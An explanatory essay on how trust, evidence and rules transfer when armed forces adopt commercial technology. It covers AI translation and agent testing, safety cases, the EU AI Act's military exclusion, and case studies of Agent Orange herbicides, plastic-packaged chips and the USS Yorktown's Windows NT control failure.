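# How trust in commercial AI systems transfers into military adoption decisions

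## What can pass from civilian to military use: trust, evidence and rules

Armed forces increasingly buy technology that companies developed and proved in civilian use, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of the most important kinds. Trust transfer occurs when buyers rely on a system in a new task or setting because of how it, or something like it, performed in another. This appeals to armed forces because civilian customers have already paid for the development and found many of the faults. Even small decisions raise the question of whether civilian experience is a good guide to war.

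Suppose an officer's battalion will run road checkpoints in a country where few of the soldiers speak the language and interpreters are scarce. A phone app translates speech in both directions, millions of travellers use it, and complaints are rare. The officer could have it on every soldier's phone within days, but must decide whether the soldiers should rely on it when they ask a driver what is in the back of the truck.

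### Confidence, evidence and rules

The app's civilian success could give the battalion confidence, meaning the soldiers' willingness to act on a translation. It could also provide evidence in the form of a reliability record (a count of a system's successes and failures in actual use) and perhaps some formal proof of safety. It could also bring rules, such as use restrictions (limits that a maker, regulator or contract sets on what a product may do), duties to report incidents, and liability when something goes wrong. People who talk about "trusting" a commercial product often mean all of these, but any part can transfer without the rest.

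Trust passes from civilian to military use more easily than evidence or rules do. Suppose half the soldiers in a battalion have used a translation app on holiday to order dinner without trouble. Those soldiers will trust it at a checkpoint, even in a dialect that its developer never tested.

Evidence can also transfer without confidence. Suppose the army buys a supermarket chain's stock-forecasting program for a depot that handles tinned food in similar quantities on a similar schedule. The chain's record is close to ideal evidence for the new job, but the depot's sergeants, who had a bad time with an earlier system, still count by hand. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O’Neill (2022) describe a similar case that didn't involve AI, in which French Army parachute regiments lost confidence when machines began to pack their parachutes. Requiring the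 machine's supervisor to jump with one of its parachutes, chosen at random, helped restore that confidence. The requirement gave the supervisor good reason to look after the machine, but it increased confidence far more than it added to the evidence, because a single safe landing is very weak evidence about a fault that might occur once in thousands of jumps.

Rules can also transfer alone. For example, the maker of a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency might license it to hospitals on condition that a doctor confirms every ranking. If an army medical corps buys the program and the contract repeats that condition, staff at a field hospital must follow it, even if nobody has tested the program on blast wounds and the medics think poorly of it. If the contract left the condition out, the program and its record would be the same, but the contract would not require a doctor to confirm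 the rankings.

Balis and O'Neill warn that under-trusting a system can be as risky as over-trusting it, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that military operators have done both, some following automation blindly and others rejecting its advice outright. The aim is calibrated trust, in which confidence matches what the system can do. Balis and O'Neill also divide trust in a military AI system into trust in its purpose, its data, its processing, its outputs and the organisation around it. They multiply these factors, so zero trust in any one makes the total zero. Nobody has a scale for the factors, so the multiplication is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows a limit of good civilian records, which are mainly evidence about outputs. Travellers' satisfaction with an app, for example, cannot settle whether it should help decide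 who gets through a checkpoint.

### What a civilian record is evidence of

In engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of situations it is used in and how often each occurs. Travellers use the program for menus, tickets and hotel desks, mostly with standard speech. At the checkpoint, it has to handle frightened drivers, running engines, and slang for cargo and weapons. The same program may fail far more often there because it handles some situations badly that are rare for travellers but common at the checkpoint.

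Assurance is documented evidence and argument, checked by someone, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it requires more than a record. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims about what must hold, evidence relevant to them, and an argument for why evidence gathered in one set of conditions supports a claim about another. That argument tends to be missing when trust transfers from civilian to military use. Any test examines a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at a limited number of sampled points and with particular measures, and each of these has to correspond to real use before the result means much.

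The difficulty is greatest for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The announcement promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices, so a system can meet every procedural requirement even though its test results are not a sound basis for predicting how it will perform in the field. They think testing can still support narrower claims, such as claims about a tightly bounded mission.

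Richard and colleagues also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, because whoever decides must also weigh operational need, cost and schedule. A battalion with no interpreters might reasonably accept a translation app that tests poorly, though its commander would still be better off knowing the results.

There is disagreement about how much of a civilian safety argument still applies in military use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take a strict view in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A safety case, the traditional form of such an argument, justifies a system for a specific application in a defined operating environment. They therefore argue that scores on general benchmarks cannot show that an AI model is fit for intelligence work or target selection. They draw a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design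 against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, gives a more hopeful answer. Civilian engineers in fields such as car making and energy often work to dependability requirements as demanding as the military's, so the white paper focuses on what must be added, tested or hardened for military use. fortiss has a stake in this answer because it offers itself as a partner for that work, and Khlaaf and Myers West are not neutral either, since they are openly hostile to the AI industry's account of safety. But the two positions are closer than they look. One of the white paper's examples is OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches simulations for situations in which automated driving functions fail. Researchers have tried it on emergency braking,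 and the white paper proposes applying the same search to a drone's navigation, looking for jamming or false signals instead of collisions. A strict reader of safety cases could agree that the method might transfer very well even though the braking results would not transfer at all.

Armed forces can close the gap with operational tests, in which a military system's real users try it in conditions like those of combat. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* calls for a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to establish whether equipment suits "typical military users", and it makes the Pentagon's test director independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. In major programmes it also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless they would help to run or maintain the system in combat. *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, from the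 director's office (DOT&E), asks for an adequate imitation of the threat, ordinary operators and maintainers, and cyber security testing. A translation app has usually not been tested in this way, and a battalion's purchase of phone software would not trigger the bar on contractors, because that rule applies to major programmes.

Commercial status is a purchasing category and does not show whether a product's civilian record still applies in military use. Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products are those that a government buys as sold on the civilian market, with little or no change. The legal definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* is stricter, requiring that a COTS item sell in substantial quantities and come to the government "without modification". But the wider legal category of "commercial product" allows minor modifications for government needs, so a product can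 keep its commercial status after someone has altered it.

A mismatch between civilian and military use is most serious in an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on an international definition, and that the American one depends on the human operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. The Pentagon's definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes such weapons even if an operator can override them. A translation app is far from being an autonomous weapon, but a camera, chip or image-recognition program with an excellent civilian record could end up inside one.

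### What changes when a civilian product goes to war

The largest change is the presence of an enemy who wants the product to fail. Users come across ordinary faults by accident, but an enemy looks for them and reuses any it finds. If the app confuses two words in some dialect, a traveller may never notice, but a smuggler who has downloaded the same app can rehearse a sentence that uses the error to get a truck past the soldiers. Sofia and colleagues list spoofed sensors, decoys, electronic interference and biased training data among the methods available to an enemy, and hold that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active. That is slightly too strong, because a program that fails under normal conditions is unlikely to do better under attack, but success under normal conditions should count for very little.

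Users and stakes also change, and a design that suited civilians can become a liability. Much civilian safety engineering relies on fail-stop behaviour, in which the system halts when it meets conditions its makers haven't validated it for. In military use, halting may itself be a failure, as when a supply vehicle stops in an ambush, so the fortiss researchers expect military systems to keep working in a degraded state. But removing the automatic stop also removes something that helped to produce the good civilian record.

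An army also cannot quickly build a record of its own. Civilian AI learns constantly from real examples, but Balis and O'Neill point out that armed forces meet their adversaries only occasionally and that a decision's effects may take a long time to appear. Exercises help, but they only approximate these encounters.

Armies also modify equipment physically, adding radios, armour, weapon mounts or extra fuel. Each addition can change the weight, heat or power supply under which the civilian version proved itself. Software changes too, though less visibly, and after enough updates the civilian record no longer describes the product in use. Richard and colleagues observe that an AI agent that retains memory between sessions is no longer quite the one that testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change.

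Secrecy makes the damage hard to see. A civilian reliability record depends on people who notice failures and report them. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how companies keep the development of AI secret and militaries classify its use, leaving outsiders little chance to examine either. Armies have a sound reason for secrecy, because a published list of failures would help the enemy. But the maker may never learn what went wrong, and the next buyer still has only the civilian figures to rely on.

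The last change is weaker regulation, and the clearest example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to systems sold for civilian purposes when an army uses them, with or without modification. A company that sells one system for both purposes must still meet the Act's requirements for civilian use, but not for military use. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

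The patient-ranking program shows which requirements the exclusion removes. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act treats systems that help decide who receives a certain medical treatment as high-risk. Their providers will have to carry out a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before sale, register the system in an EU database and report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign a competent person to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers will also have to repeat the assessment if the system or its purpose changes substantially. A move to military use may be the most drastic change of purpose there is, but because of the exclusion, the Act does not require a new assessment for it.

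The recital justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security belongs to the member states alone and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. That is reasonable if equally demanding requirements replace the civilian ones. An operational test can be more demanding than anything a civilian regulator requires, but the exclusion does not require one, and whether one takes place depends on the country and the purchase. The exclusion's scope is also unclear because, as Verfassungsblog argues, the line between national security, which it covers, and public security, which it does not, is hard to draw in practice.

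### Five questions for comparing cases

Cases as different as a herbicide and a chatbot become comparable only through a fixed set of questions.

1. What assurance existed before the transfer, and for what stated use?
2. What changed in the product, its users, its surroundings or its opponents?
3. Who checked again, and how independent were they of the seller and the buyer?
4. Which rules survived, and could anyone enforce them?
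5. What happened?

The officer at the checkpoint can answer the first four questions before handing out any phones. If the answer to the third is "nobody", the battalion would learn more from a few days' trial with native speakers, some of them trying to deceive the app, than from another million travellers using it. The fifth question needs more care than it seems to, because an untested system can get lucky, and where an army classifies its failures, a clean public record may mean only that outsiders haven't seen them.

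## Farm herbicides in Vietnam

The weedkillers 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T are synthetic plant hormones, which probably kill plants by making them grow too fast. In January 1962 the US Air Force began spraying mixtures of the two over South Vietnam, first to strip the jungle that hid guerrillas and later also to destroy their crops. The programme, Operation Ranch Hand, lasted until 1971.

By 1962 both chemicals were ordinary commercial products in the United States. MacLeod's *Report on 2,4,5-T* (1971), written by a panel of scientists advising the White House, dates the first registration of 2,4,5-T to March 1948. In 1964 Americans treated nearly 8 million acres with it, mostly rangeland, pasture, and strips beside roads and under power lines. The military changed the formula very little. Agent Orange, its main mixture from 1965, was half 2,4-D and half 2,4,5-T, and a commercial brush killer of the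 early 1950s had contained the same two chemicals in almost equal amounts.

### The appeal to civilian use

*Operation Ranch Hand* (Buckingham, 1982), the official Air Force history, describes the advice President Kennedy received in November 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that clearing Vietnamese roadsides would be much like what Americans already did on their own rights of way. He had more doubts about killing crops, which he expected to look far worse to the rest of the world. Kennedy approved a limited programme that would start with key roads.

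In a secret telegram to the embassy in Saigon in December 1961, the State Department proposed telling the press that the herbicides resembled those Americans used every day to clear rights of way and that, "as our people know from experience", they were "not harmful to humans, animals, or the soil". The department also hoped that publicity about roads would help answer criticism of later phases, including "food denial". Officials were therefore planning to defend those phases with a comparison that fitted only the clearing of roadsides.

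The proposed answer mentioned only defoliants "of the 2-4D variety", but Agent Purple, the main mixture of the first years, was half 2,4,5-T. Civilian toxicologists had made a similar transfer of trust before the military did. According to MacLeod's panel, they inferred much of what they believed about 2,4,5-T from experiments with 2,4-D.

Officials seem to have believed their own claims that the spray was harmless. The telegram gives its harmlessness as a reason for playing the operation down, and Buckingham writes that people believed this at the time. In a 1965 news report reproduced by Realtime1960s, military officials were still describing the sprays as ordinary compounds of the kind Americans used on ragweed and poison ivy. The National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* (2018), part of a long series of reviews for the US government, explains that the troops who mixed and loaded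 herbicides typically worked without protective gloves or coveralls because nobody thought the chemicals were an important hazard.

The military tested the herbicides mainly to see whether they removed leaves. In 1959, for example, a helicopter sprayed both chemicals on sugar maples that were blocking the view of an artillery range at Camp Drum, New York. The leaves began to fall a month later.

### How spraying in Vietnam differed

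Ranch Hand aircraft applied about 26 pounds of Orange per acre, of which 13 pounds were 2,4,5-T. MacLeod's panel put this at two to six times the rate on American rangeland. On rights of way, which Gilpatric had chosen for his comparison, Americans used about two pounds of 2,4,5-T per acre in 1964, roughly a sixth of the military rate. *A History of Agent Orange Use*, by the environmental consultancy Hatfield Group, puts the military rate at 27 times "most domestic applications". The estimates probably differ because they use different civilian baselines, since the registered rate for cereals was only half a pound per acre.

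The area sprayed grew from 4,940 acres in 1962 to almost 1.5 million in 1967. The National Academies report an estimate of about 18 million gallons sprayed over 3.6 million acres between August 1965 and February 1971. They also report a later reanalysis that raised the volume for the whole war to about 20 million gallons. Buckingham estimates that the spray reached 20 per cent of South Vietnam's jungles, including 36 per cent of its mangrove forests.

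Americans treated more land than that in a single year, so total area did not set Vietnam apart. Much of the spraying in the United States was done in narrow strips, and farm statistics sometimes counted a whole field when the farmer had treated only patches of it. In Vietnam, formations of three to nine aircraft sprayed forest, with each aircraft covering a swath 240 feet wide, and they returned to some areas. The panel's yearly figures for 1962 to 1968 add up to nearly 3.8 million acres, more than the academies' total for a period that runs through 1971. This is consistent with aircraft spraying the same ground more than once, although the two counts come from different records.

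The people exposed to the spray in Vietnam also lived differently from those in the United States. American registrations limited the season and dose and carried warnings, such as not to give treated pond water to livestock. Many Vietnamese villagers drank from shallow open wells or collected rain from thatched roofs, and the herbicides in Orange were in a form that evaporated easily in the heat and could drift. The panel calculated that, in an extreme case, a pregnant woman who ate only food from freshly sprayed land might take in enough 2,4,5-T to harm an embryo, judging by some of the animal data. The panel thought this very unlikely, but American regulators had never had to consider it when registering the herbicide.

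Ranch Hand's own rules at first required the US embassy, the American military command and the South Vietnamese government to approve every mission. But these controls dealt mainly with politics, propaganda and whose crops the spray might hit, and Washington gradually relaxed them.

### The contaminant

Making 2,4,5-T can also produce a dioxin called TCDD. Manufacturers first heat chlorinated benzene under pressure, and if the temperature or pressure is wrong, pairs of molecules join to form TCDD. In male rats, the single dose that killed half the animals was more than 20,000 times larger for 2,4,5-T than for TCDD.

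The warnings came from factories that made 2,4,5-T. In 1949 an accident at a Monsanto plant in the United States led to 117 cases of chloracne, a severe and lasting skin disease, and in 1957 German researchers traced chloracne in other 2,4,5-T workers to dioxin. Routine quality control would not have detected a contaminant at a few parts per million (ppm), because manufacturers usually measured the total acid in the product, and a batch could meet the 97 per cent specification when only 85 per cent of it was 2,4,5-T.

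The war then changed how companies made the product. American output of 2,4,5-T rose from 7.9 million pounds in 1960 to 42.5 million in 1968, and in 1964 Dow Chemical altered its reaction conditions to produce more. Its workers developed chloracne. Dow closed the plant, warned its competitors early in 1965, and by 1966 had a new plant that kept dioxin below 1 ppm. Other companies were slower to reduce dioxin. MacLeod's panel published figures from one whose product had contained 5 to 12 ppm before the wartime expansion. Some of its batches reached 32 ppm in the mid-1960s, and some still contained 25 ppm near the end of the decade.

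Those figures show that civilian 2,4,5-T was already contaminated, which complicates the Hatfield Group's explanation that hurried wartime production made Orange dirtier than the farm product. Production for the war probably did make the contamination worse.

Nobody recorded how much dioxin each shipment to Vietnam contained. According to the National Academies, tests on leftover Agent Orange found concentrations from less than 0.05 ppm to almost 50 ppm, with averages of 2 to 3 ppm. Later researchers put the mean nearer 13 ppm and estimated that about 366 kilograms of TCDD, the dioxin in Agent Orange, reached Vietnam. TCDD also lasts far longer than the herbicide. In soil, 2,4,5-T largely disappears within about three months, so it did not build up on farms sprayed once a year. TCDD below the surface can have a half-life of more than a century, so each new spraying added to what was already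 there.

### The Bionetics study

Evidence of another danger came from a civilian health agency, the National Cancer Institute. In 1963 it hired Bionetics Research Laboratories, a contractor in Virginia, to screen pesticides and industrial chemicals for their potential to cause cancer, birth defects and genetic damage. In *Statement of Dr. Jesse Steinfeld, Surgeon General*, Steinfeld (1970) told a Senate subcommittee what happened next and when.

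The first sign of harm came in June 1966, when mice injected with 2,4,5-T during pregnancy produced more offspring with cystic kidneys. A second strain showed a similar effect in November. Because people are not exposed to weedkiller by injection, the scientists treated the results as uncertain and repeated the work, but they did not begin feeding the chemical to mice until January 1968. Mice fed the chemical also produced offspring with cystic kidneys and cleft palates. In one strain at the highest oral dose, an average of 70 per cent of the foetuses in a litter were abnormal, compared with 14 per cent in the comparison group.

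Bionetics delivered a draft report in September 1968, and the Food and Drug Administration had the raw data a month later. Regulators and chemical companies saw a preliminary report in January 1969, while government scientists prioritised analysing the cancer results. The findings became public only in October 1969. According to an advisory committee's report to the Environmental Protection Agency, their release prompted the White House to announce restrictions on 29 October. The restrictions limited spraying in Vietnam to unpopulated areas.

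MacLeod's panel called the delay "inordinate". Some of it was ordinary scientific caution, but the delay was harmful because Ranch Hand sprayed about 2.75 million acres in 1967 and 1968, nearly three-quarters of the area it had sprayed since 1962.

The study had weaknesses. The panel complained that it used too few animals, that even untreated mice had a high rate of defects, and that known causes of birth defects did not produce them consistently. Manufacturers objected that the test sample contained about 27 ppm of dioxin, far more than their current product. That was fair for Dow's new plant but less so for other suppliers, and some drums of Orange contained more dioxin than the sample. Government scientists then repeated the experiments with much purer 2,4,5-T. In mice, both the purified herbicide and dioxin alone caused defects at high doses, while in rats the harm seemed to come from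 the dioxin. So cleaner manufacturing might not have removed the whole problem.

Those results led to further restrictions on 15 April 1970. The government immediately suspended the use of liquid 2,4,5-T around homes and on lakes, ponds and ditch banks, according to the USDA press release *Home Use of 2,4,5-T Suspended* (1970). It also planned to cancel the remaining household uses and all uses on food crops, although a cancellation allowed use to continue during appeals. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard suspended 2,4,5-T in Vietnam the same day, according to The Texas Observer (1974). Other herbicides remained in military use into 1971.

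After the military stopped spraying the herbicide, it was still registered for use on American rights of way. Officials had cited that use in 1961 to justify the spraying. Keeping it legal makes some sense because pregnant women were less likely to be exposed under a power line than in a garden. But it also shows that the safety of that use was weak evidence for the safety of spraying a populated country.

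### A weak record before the war

The military relied on civilian safety evidence to justify far heavier use than that evidence could support, and the evidence was thin even for farm use. The first published toxicity study of 2,4,5-T appeared in 1953, five years after registration, and used as few as one dog per dose. Before the Bionetics study, no experiment had lasted longer than 90 days. Dow had done more work but never published the details.

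Twenty years of use did not amount to a reliability record either, because hardly anyone was counting the failures that mattered. The Food and Drug Administration found residues in only 25 of about 5,300 food samples over four years. Steinfeld said that this had justified the chemical's use on food crops, "in the absence of any known toxicity". But the monitoring could only show how much 2,4,5-T was in food, and nobody had looked properly for the harm it might do to people who ate it. Steinfeld admitted that it had not been tested for birth defects: "we permitted the utilization of the material without testing". This was weaker evidence than a careful count of failures, which can itself become less reliable when conditions change, as it does for driverless cars.

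Both faults mattered. The aircraft would have spread dioxin even at American application rates, and an uncontaminated product would still have been sprayed far more heavily than its registration allowed, over people whose exposure was never considered when it was registered.

The military could have found the first fault by comparing the American instructions with its own flight plans. The second was harder to see because someone had to doubt a product that a civilian regulator had approved. But dioxin had been identified in the medical literature in 1957, before the first Ranch Hand flight, and by 1966 Dow was showing that cleaner production was possible. The military was buying so much of the national output that it could have insisted on cleaner production.

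### What is known about the health effects

The link between dioxin and chloracne in factory workers is firm, but the evidence for most other diseases is statistical. At Congress's request, the National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* (2016) and its companion volumes assess whether each disease is associated with exposure. An association is a weaker finding than proof that the herbicides caused a particular veteran's illness. The strongest category of evidence includes non-Hodgkin lymphoma and soft tissue sarcoma. A press release reposted by Therapy Toronto says the 2016 volume moved bladder cancer and hypothyroidism into the weaker "limited or suggestive" category and moved spina bifida in veterans' children down to "inadequate or insufficient".

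Poor exposure records cause much of the difficulty. The military did not track where each soldier went in relation to the spraying, and nobody measured the chemicals around them at the time. Ranch Hand crews are easier to study. In 2002 their median blood level of TCDD was still more than twice that of comparable airmen, though workers who manufactured herbicides had far higher levels. U.S. Medicine quotes the 2018 committee's conclusion that "significant gaps in knowledge remain".

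The gaps in the data are wider for the Vietnamese. South Vietnamese newspapers reported birth defects in sprayed areas in the summer of 1969, but MacLeod's panel could not tell whether defects had increased, because no accurate figures existed from before or after the spraying. In a student thesis, Edmoundson (2017) puts the number of people in Vietnam with diseases associated with Agent Orange at up to three million. Without measurements of individual exposure, nobody can say how many of them would have become ill anyway.

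## Commercial chips and software in US weapons and ships

Electronics had a much better civilian record than herbicides, because car and computer makers tracked failures closely and paid for many of them. Commercial electronics was also advancing quickly, and in 1994 the Pentagon made commercial technology its default.

### The commercial preference

Until then, Pentagon contracts often specified how to make a product as well as what it had to do. According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), the department had more than 30,000 military-only specifications, of the kind that led to $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies.

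On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the default of using military specifications in the Department of Defense memo *Specifications & Standards* (1994). Buyers now had to describe the performance they needed, for example a radio that works at −40 °C, and leave the detailed design to the supplier. If that was impracticable, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort", and only with a waiver. The Navy's nuclear propulsion plants remained under their own rules.

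Perry wanted lower costs and newer technology. He said the Pentagon could not afford "a separate defense industrial sector" and was missing advances every week. The Pentagon expected the change to save close to $1 billion a year. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that the department had been trying to rely less on military specifications for over 20 years, with modest success. The waiver gave the new attempt more force, because anyone who wanted the military version now had to justify it.

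Perry also ordered the services to replace some government testing and inspection with process controls and civilian standards. Military specifications added expense, but they also assured buyers that a part had passed a known set of tests. A buyer who dropped a specification had to find out what the civilian tests covered.

Congress put a similar preference into law with the *Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994*, which Congressional Quarterly (1995) describes as encouraging agencies to buy off the shelf instead of negotiating for items built to unique government specifications. The civilian agencies' version, the U.S. Code's *Preference for acquisition of commercial items*, works mainly by requiring officials to state their needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that commercial items can compete. But the preference applies to commercial items "suitable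 to meet the executive agency's needs", so someone still has to judge whether an item is suitable.

The preference has become much stronger since 2025. That April, the White House's executive order *Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base* (2025) called for "a first preference for commercial solutions" in defence buying and told the Pentagon to assess its buyers partly on whether they consider such solutions first. Nine days later, a companion order for all agencies, the White House's *Ensuring Commercial, Cost-Effective Solutions in Federal Contracts* (2025), accused earlier administrations of evading the preferences already in law. In November, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* introduced memos meant to speed up buying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition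 Reforms* described a draft that would have required both a commercial-first approach and "more adaptable testing approaches". The Pentagon's 2026 rule on fielding new AI models quickly is part of the same policy.

Congress then tightened the law in its defence act for fiscal year 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* (2026) that the preference, which used to bind only officials, now also covers contractors and their subcontractors. Officials need senior-level documentation before they choose a non-commercial vendor, according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication. Another law firm, Taft, reports in *FY26 NDAA* that the act also requires guidance on letting companies cite commercial projects as past performance when they bid. This brings trust from commercial work into procurement rules, although it concerns the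 company's record more than the product's.

A good argument for preferring commercial products is that commercial firms lead in 11 of the Pentagon's 14 critical technology areas, including AI, according to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*. But the April 2025 order's definition of commercial solutions includes "other industry solutions funded by private investment that meet military needs". A start-up could therefore use investors' money to build a drone solely for armies and qualify without a single civilian customer. The preference often leads officials to products with long civilian records, but it can also lead them to products with none.

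### Plastic chips

A microchip contains a small piece of silicon, called the die, and fine wires that connect it to the metal legs on the outside. The military traditionally required sealed packages, in which the die sits in an airtight cavity, usually inside ceramic or metal. In a plastic-encapsulated chip, the plastic directly touches the die and its connections, according to Renegar, of the Alabama company CAS.

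The military had good reason to distrust chips packaged in plastic. Water vapour passes slowly through plastic, and impurities in the early moulding compounds made the moisture far more harmful. Sharma, of NASA's electronic parts programme, describes the effect on early plastic chips as devastating. The circuits were usually sound, and the failures were chemical or mechanical, such as "purple plague", in which voids form where a wire joins the die.

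Civilian demand helped to change this. Car and computer makers bought plastic chips in enormous numbers, which gave chip makers a reason to improve them and plenty of failures to learn from. Electronic Design's *Environmental testing of plastic encapsulated microcircuits* put the car industry's use alone at 2.7 million a day. At that rate, a defect found in one chip per million would affect nearly 1,000 chips a year, and warranty claims would give manufacturers a reason to trace it. Cars also expose chips to heat, cold, damp and vibration, so the chips' record in cars covers many of the stresses they would face in a military truck.

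By September 1994, two engineers at the chip maker Harris Semiconductor judged plastic chips "closely equivalent, and in some ways superior" to sealed chips in quality and reliability (Schultz and Gottesfeld, 1994, *Reliability Considerations for Using Plastic-Encapsulated Microcircuits in Military Applications*). Harris had a commercial interest in the subject, but the engineers did not recommend plastic chips for every use. They argued that reliable military use depended on matching the chips to conditions they could withstand.

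The Army had its own evidence on plastic packages 16 years before Perry's memo. Over seven years, it tested 5,688 transistors and 1,316 microcircuits in the humid Panama Canal Zone, one of the hardest environments for plastic. Some were powered and others were in storage. The *US Army Panama field test of plastic encapsulated devices* (1978) reports that certain types of plastic package did as well as sealed ceramic ones, in a trial totaling more than 175 million device-hours (the number of devices multiplied by the hours each spent on test).

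The civilian record was weaker on temperature. Makers typically guarantee ordinary commercial chips from 0 to 70 °C, while the traditional military range runs from −55 to 125 °C. Contractors therefore "upscreened" commercial chips, testing them across the wider range and using those that still worked properly. These tests produced a great deal of data on electrical performance. But Kessler (2003), in *New tools help gauge reliability of plastic-packaged components*, pointed out that failures in the field often begin in the package. A chip can pass an electrical test at −55 °C and still have a flaw in its plastic that causes a failure years later.

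Long storage was even harder to judge from civilian experience. A missile may sit without power for a decade or more and then have to work once, whereas a car's chips run regularly and their own heat helps keep them dry. Engineers can imitate years of damp storage by putting chips in a hot, humid, pressurised chamber, but they must assume that fast damage resembles slow damage. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had little experience of plastic parts in the systems that arm and fire those weapons, so it set up its own environmental comparison of plastic and ceramic transistors. Sweet, Wavrik and colleagues describe it in *WRCIP Environmental Test Shoot-out, PEMS vs. CHP Surface Mount Transistors*.

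Later experience supports using plastic packages, but not treating them as equal to ceramic everywhere. *Failure Modes Associated with Plastic Packages and Copper Bond Wires* draws on 15 years of tests covering more than 400 batches. It calls plastic packages "inherently less reliable" than ceramic for aerospace and defence, but says they can succeed if engineers qualify them for the intended application. Schultz and Gottesfeld had given similar advice, though they rated plastic more highly. A guide from NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, likewise allows for consumer, industrial and automotive chips but rates consumer-grade plastic ones the riskiest.

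Testing also has to continue because chip makers change their products to suit civilian customers. Many have replaced gold wires with cheaper copper ones, for example, and copper-wired chips can fail in ways that the record of gold-wired chips does not cover.

Despite these limits, plastic chips are the strongest case for successful transfer among the older technologies, because their civilian record was large and covered many of the relevant stresses. Engineers also knew which military conditions the record left out and how to test for them.

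### The USS Yorktown

In a more ambitious programme, Smart Ship, the Navy aimed to run warships with fewer sailors by using networked PCs to monitor the engines, help steer and track damage. The test ship was the cruiser USS Yorktown, whose PCs ran Windows NT 4.0, a commercial Microsoft operating system. Its crew shrank by about a tenth, saving more than $2.8 million a year.

Civilian experience made the plan look reasonable. *The New Navy Smarter Ships, Smaller Crews* (Eisman, 1997) reported that container ships and tankers had used similar automation for years. The Navy said it chose Windows NT for its reliability, low cost and ease of integration. According to *Smart ship* (Rhea, 1998), young sailors also needed less training because they already knew Windows.

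But the machinery-control program was first developed by the Canadian company CAE under a Navy contract, not as a civilian product, and its control code dated largely from 1993. CAE moved the operators' screens to NT because the Navy had made it the standard for Smart Ship, as the company explained in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998). NT's record in offices was therefore little evidence of how NT and the control program would behave together at sea.

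On 21 September 1997 the Yorktown was manoeuvring off Cape Charles, Virginia, when its control network failed. Navy accounts in Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998) and Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) give the following sequence:

1. A fuel valve was closed, but the control system did not show it as closed.
2. A petty officer tried to correct the reading by hand and entered a zero in the system's database program.
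3. The program tried to divide by the zero, and the database overflowed.
4. The overflow crashed every console on the network and the 27 terminals connected to the ship's machinery.
5. The crew lost control of the propulsion system, and the ship stopped.

Accounts differ on how long the ship was out of action. Atlantic Fleet officials said that it was dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced the fleet's control systems, said that the repair took two days at the pier. Both figures could be right, because a ship can move again before repairs are finished. But Rhea reports that Richard Rushton, the captain during most of the trial, described two power losses of about 30 minutes each.

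DiGiorgio said that the Yorktown had to be towed home, while the Navy insisted that it returned under its own power. Eisman, writing in a newspaper less than a month after the failure, reported that the ship "pulled into Norfolk the next morning" for the contractor's experts to examine the software, and did not mention a tow. That slightly favours the Navy's account, although Ron Redman, an official in the Aegis cruiser programme, said that system failures had led to several tows.

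There was a sharper dispute over blame, which DiGiorgio placed on NT. Redman said that NT had caused other shutdowns and that Unix, an older operating system, was better for controlling machinery. Microsoft, CAE and Rushton denied that NT was at fault. In Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998), the Navy official leading the inquiry said that the failure looked like "a basic programming problem". Most of NT's defenders had an interest in clearing it, since the Navy had already chosen it as a standard for the Atlantic and Pacific fleets.

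Even so, the evidence points mainly to the application. A program should reject a zero before dividing by it. One of the Yorktown's petty officers later said that the crew could restore everything by changing the zero to any other number, which would be unlikely to work if the operating system were at fault. DiGiorgio's more convincing criticism was that the network did little to contain errors when programs shared bad data. An operating system can limit the damage one program does to the rest of a computer, but it cannot by itself stop a shared database from sending the same bad value to many computers. NT could still have caused the other shutdowns that Redman described.

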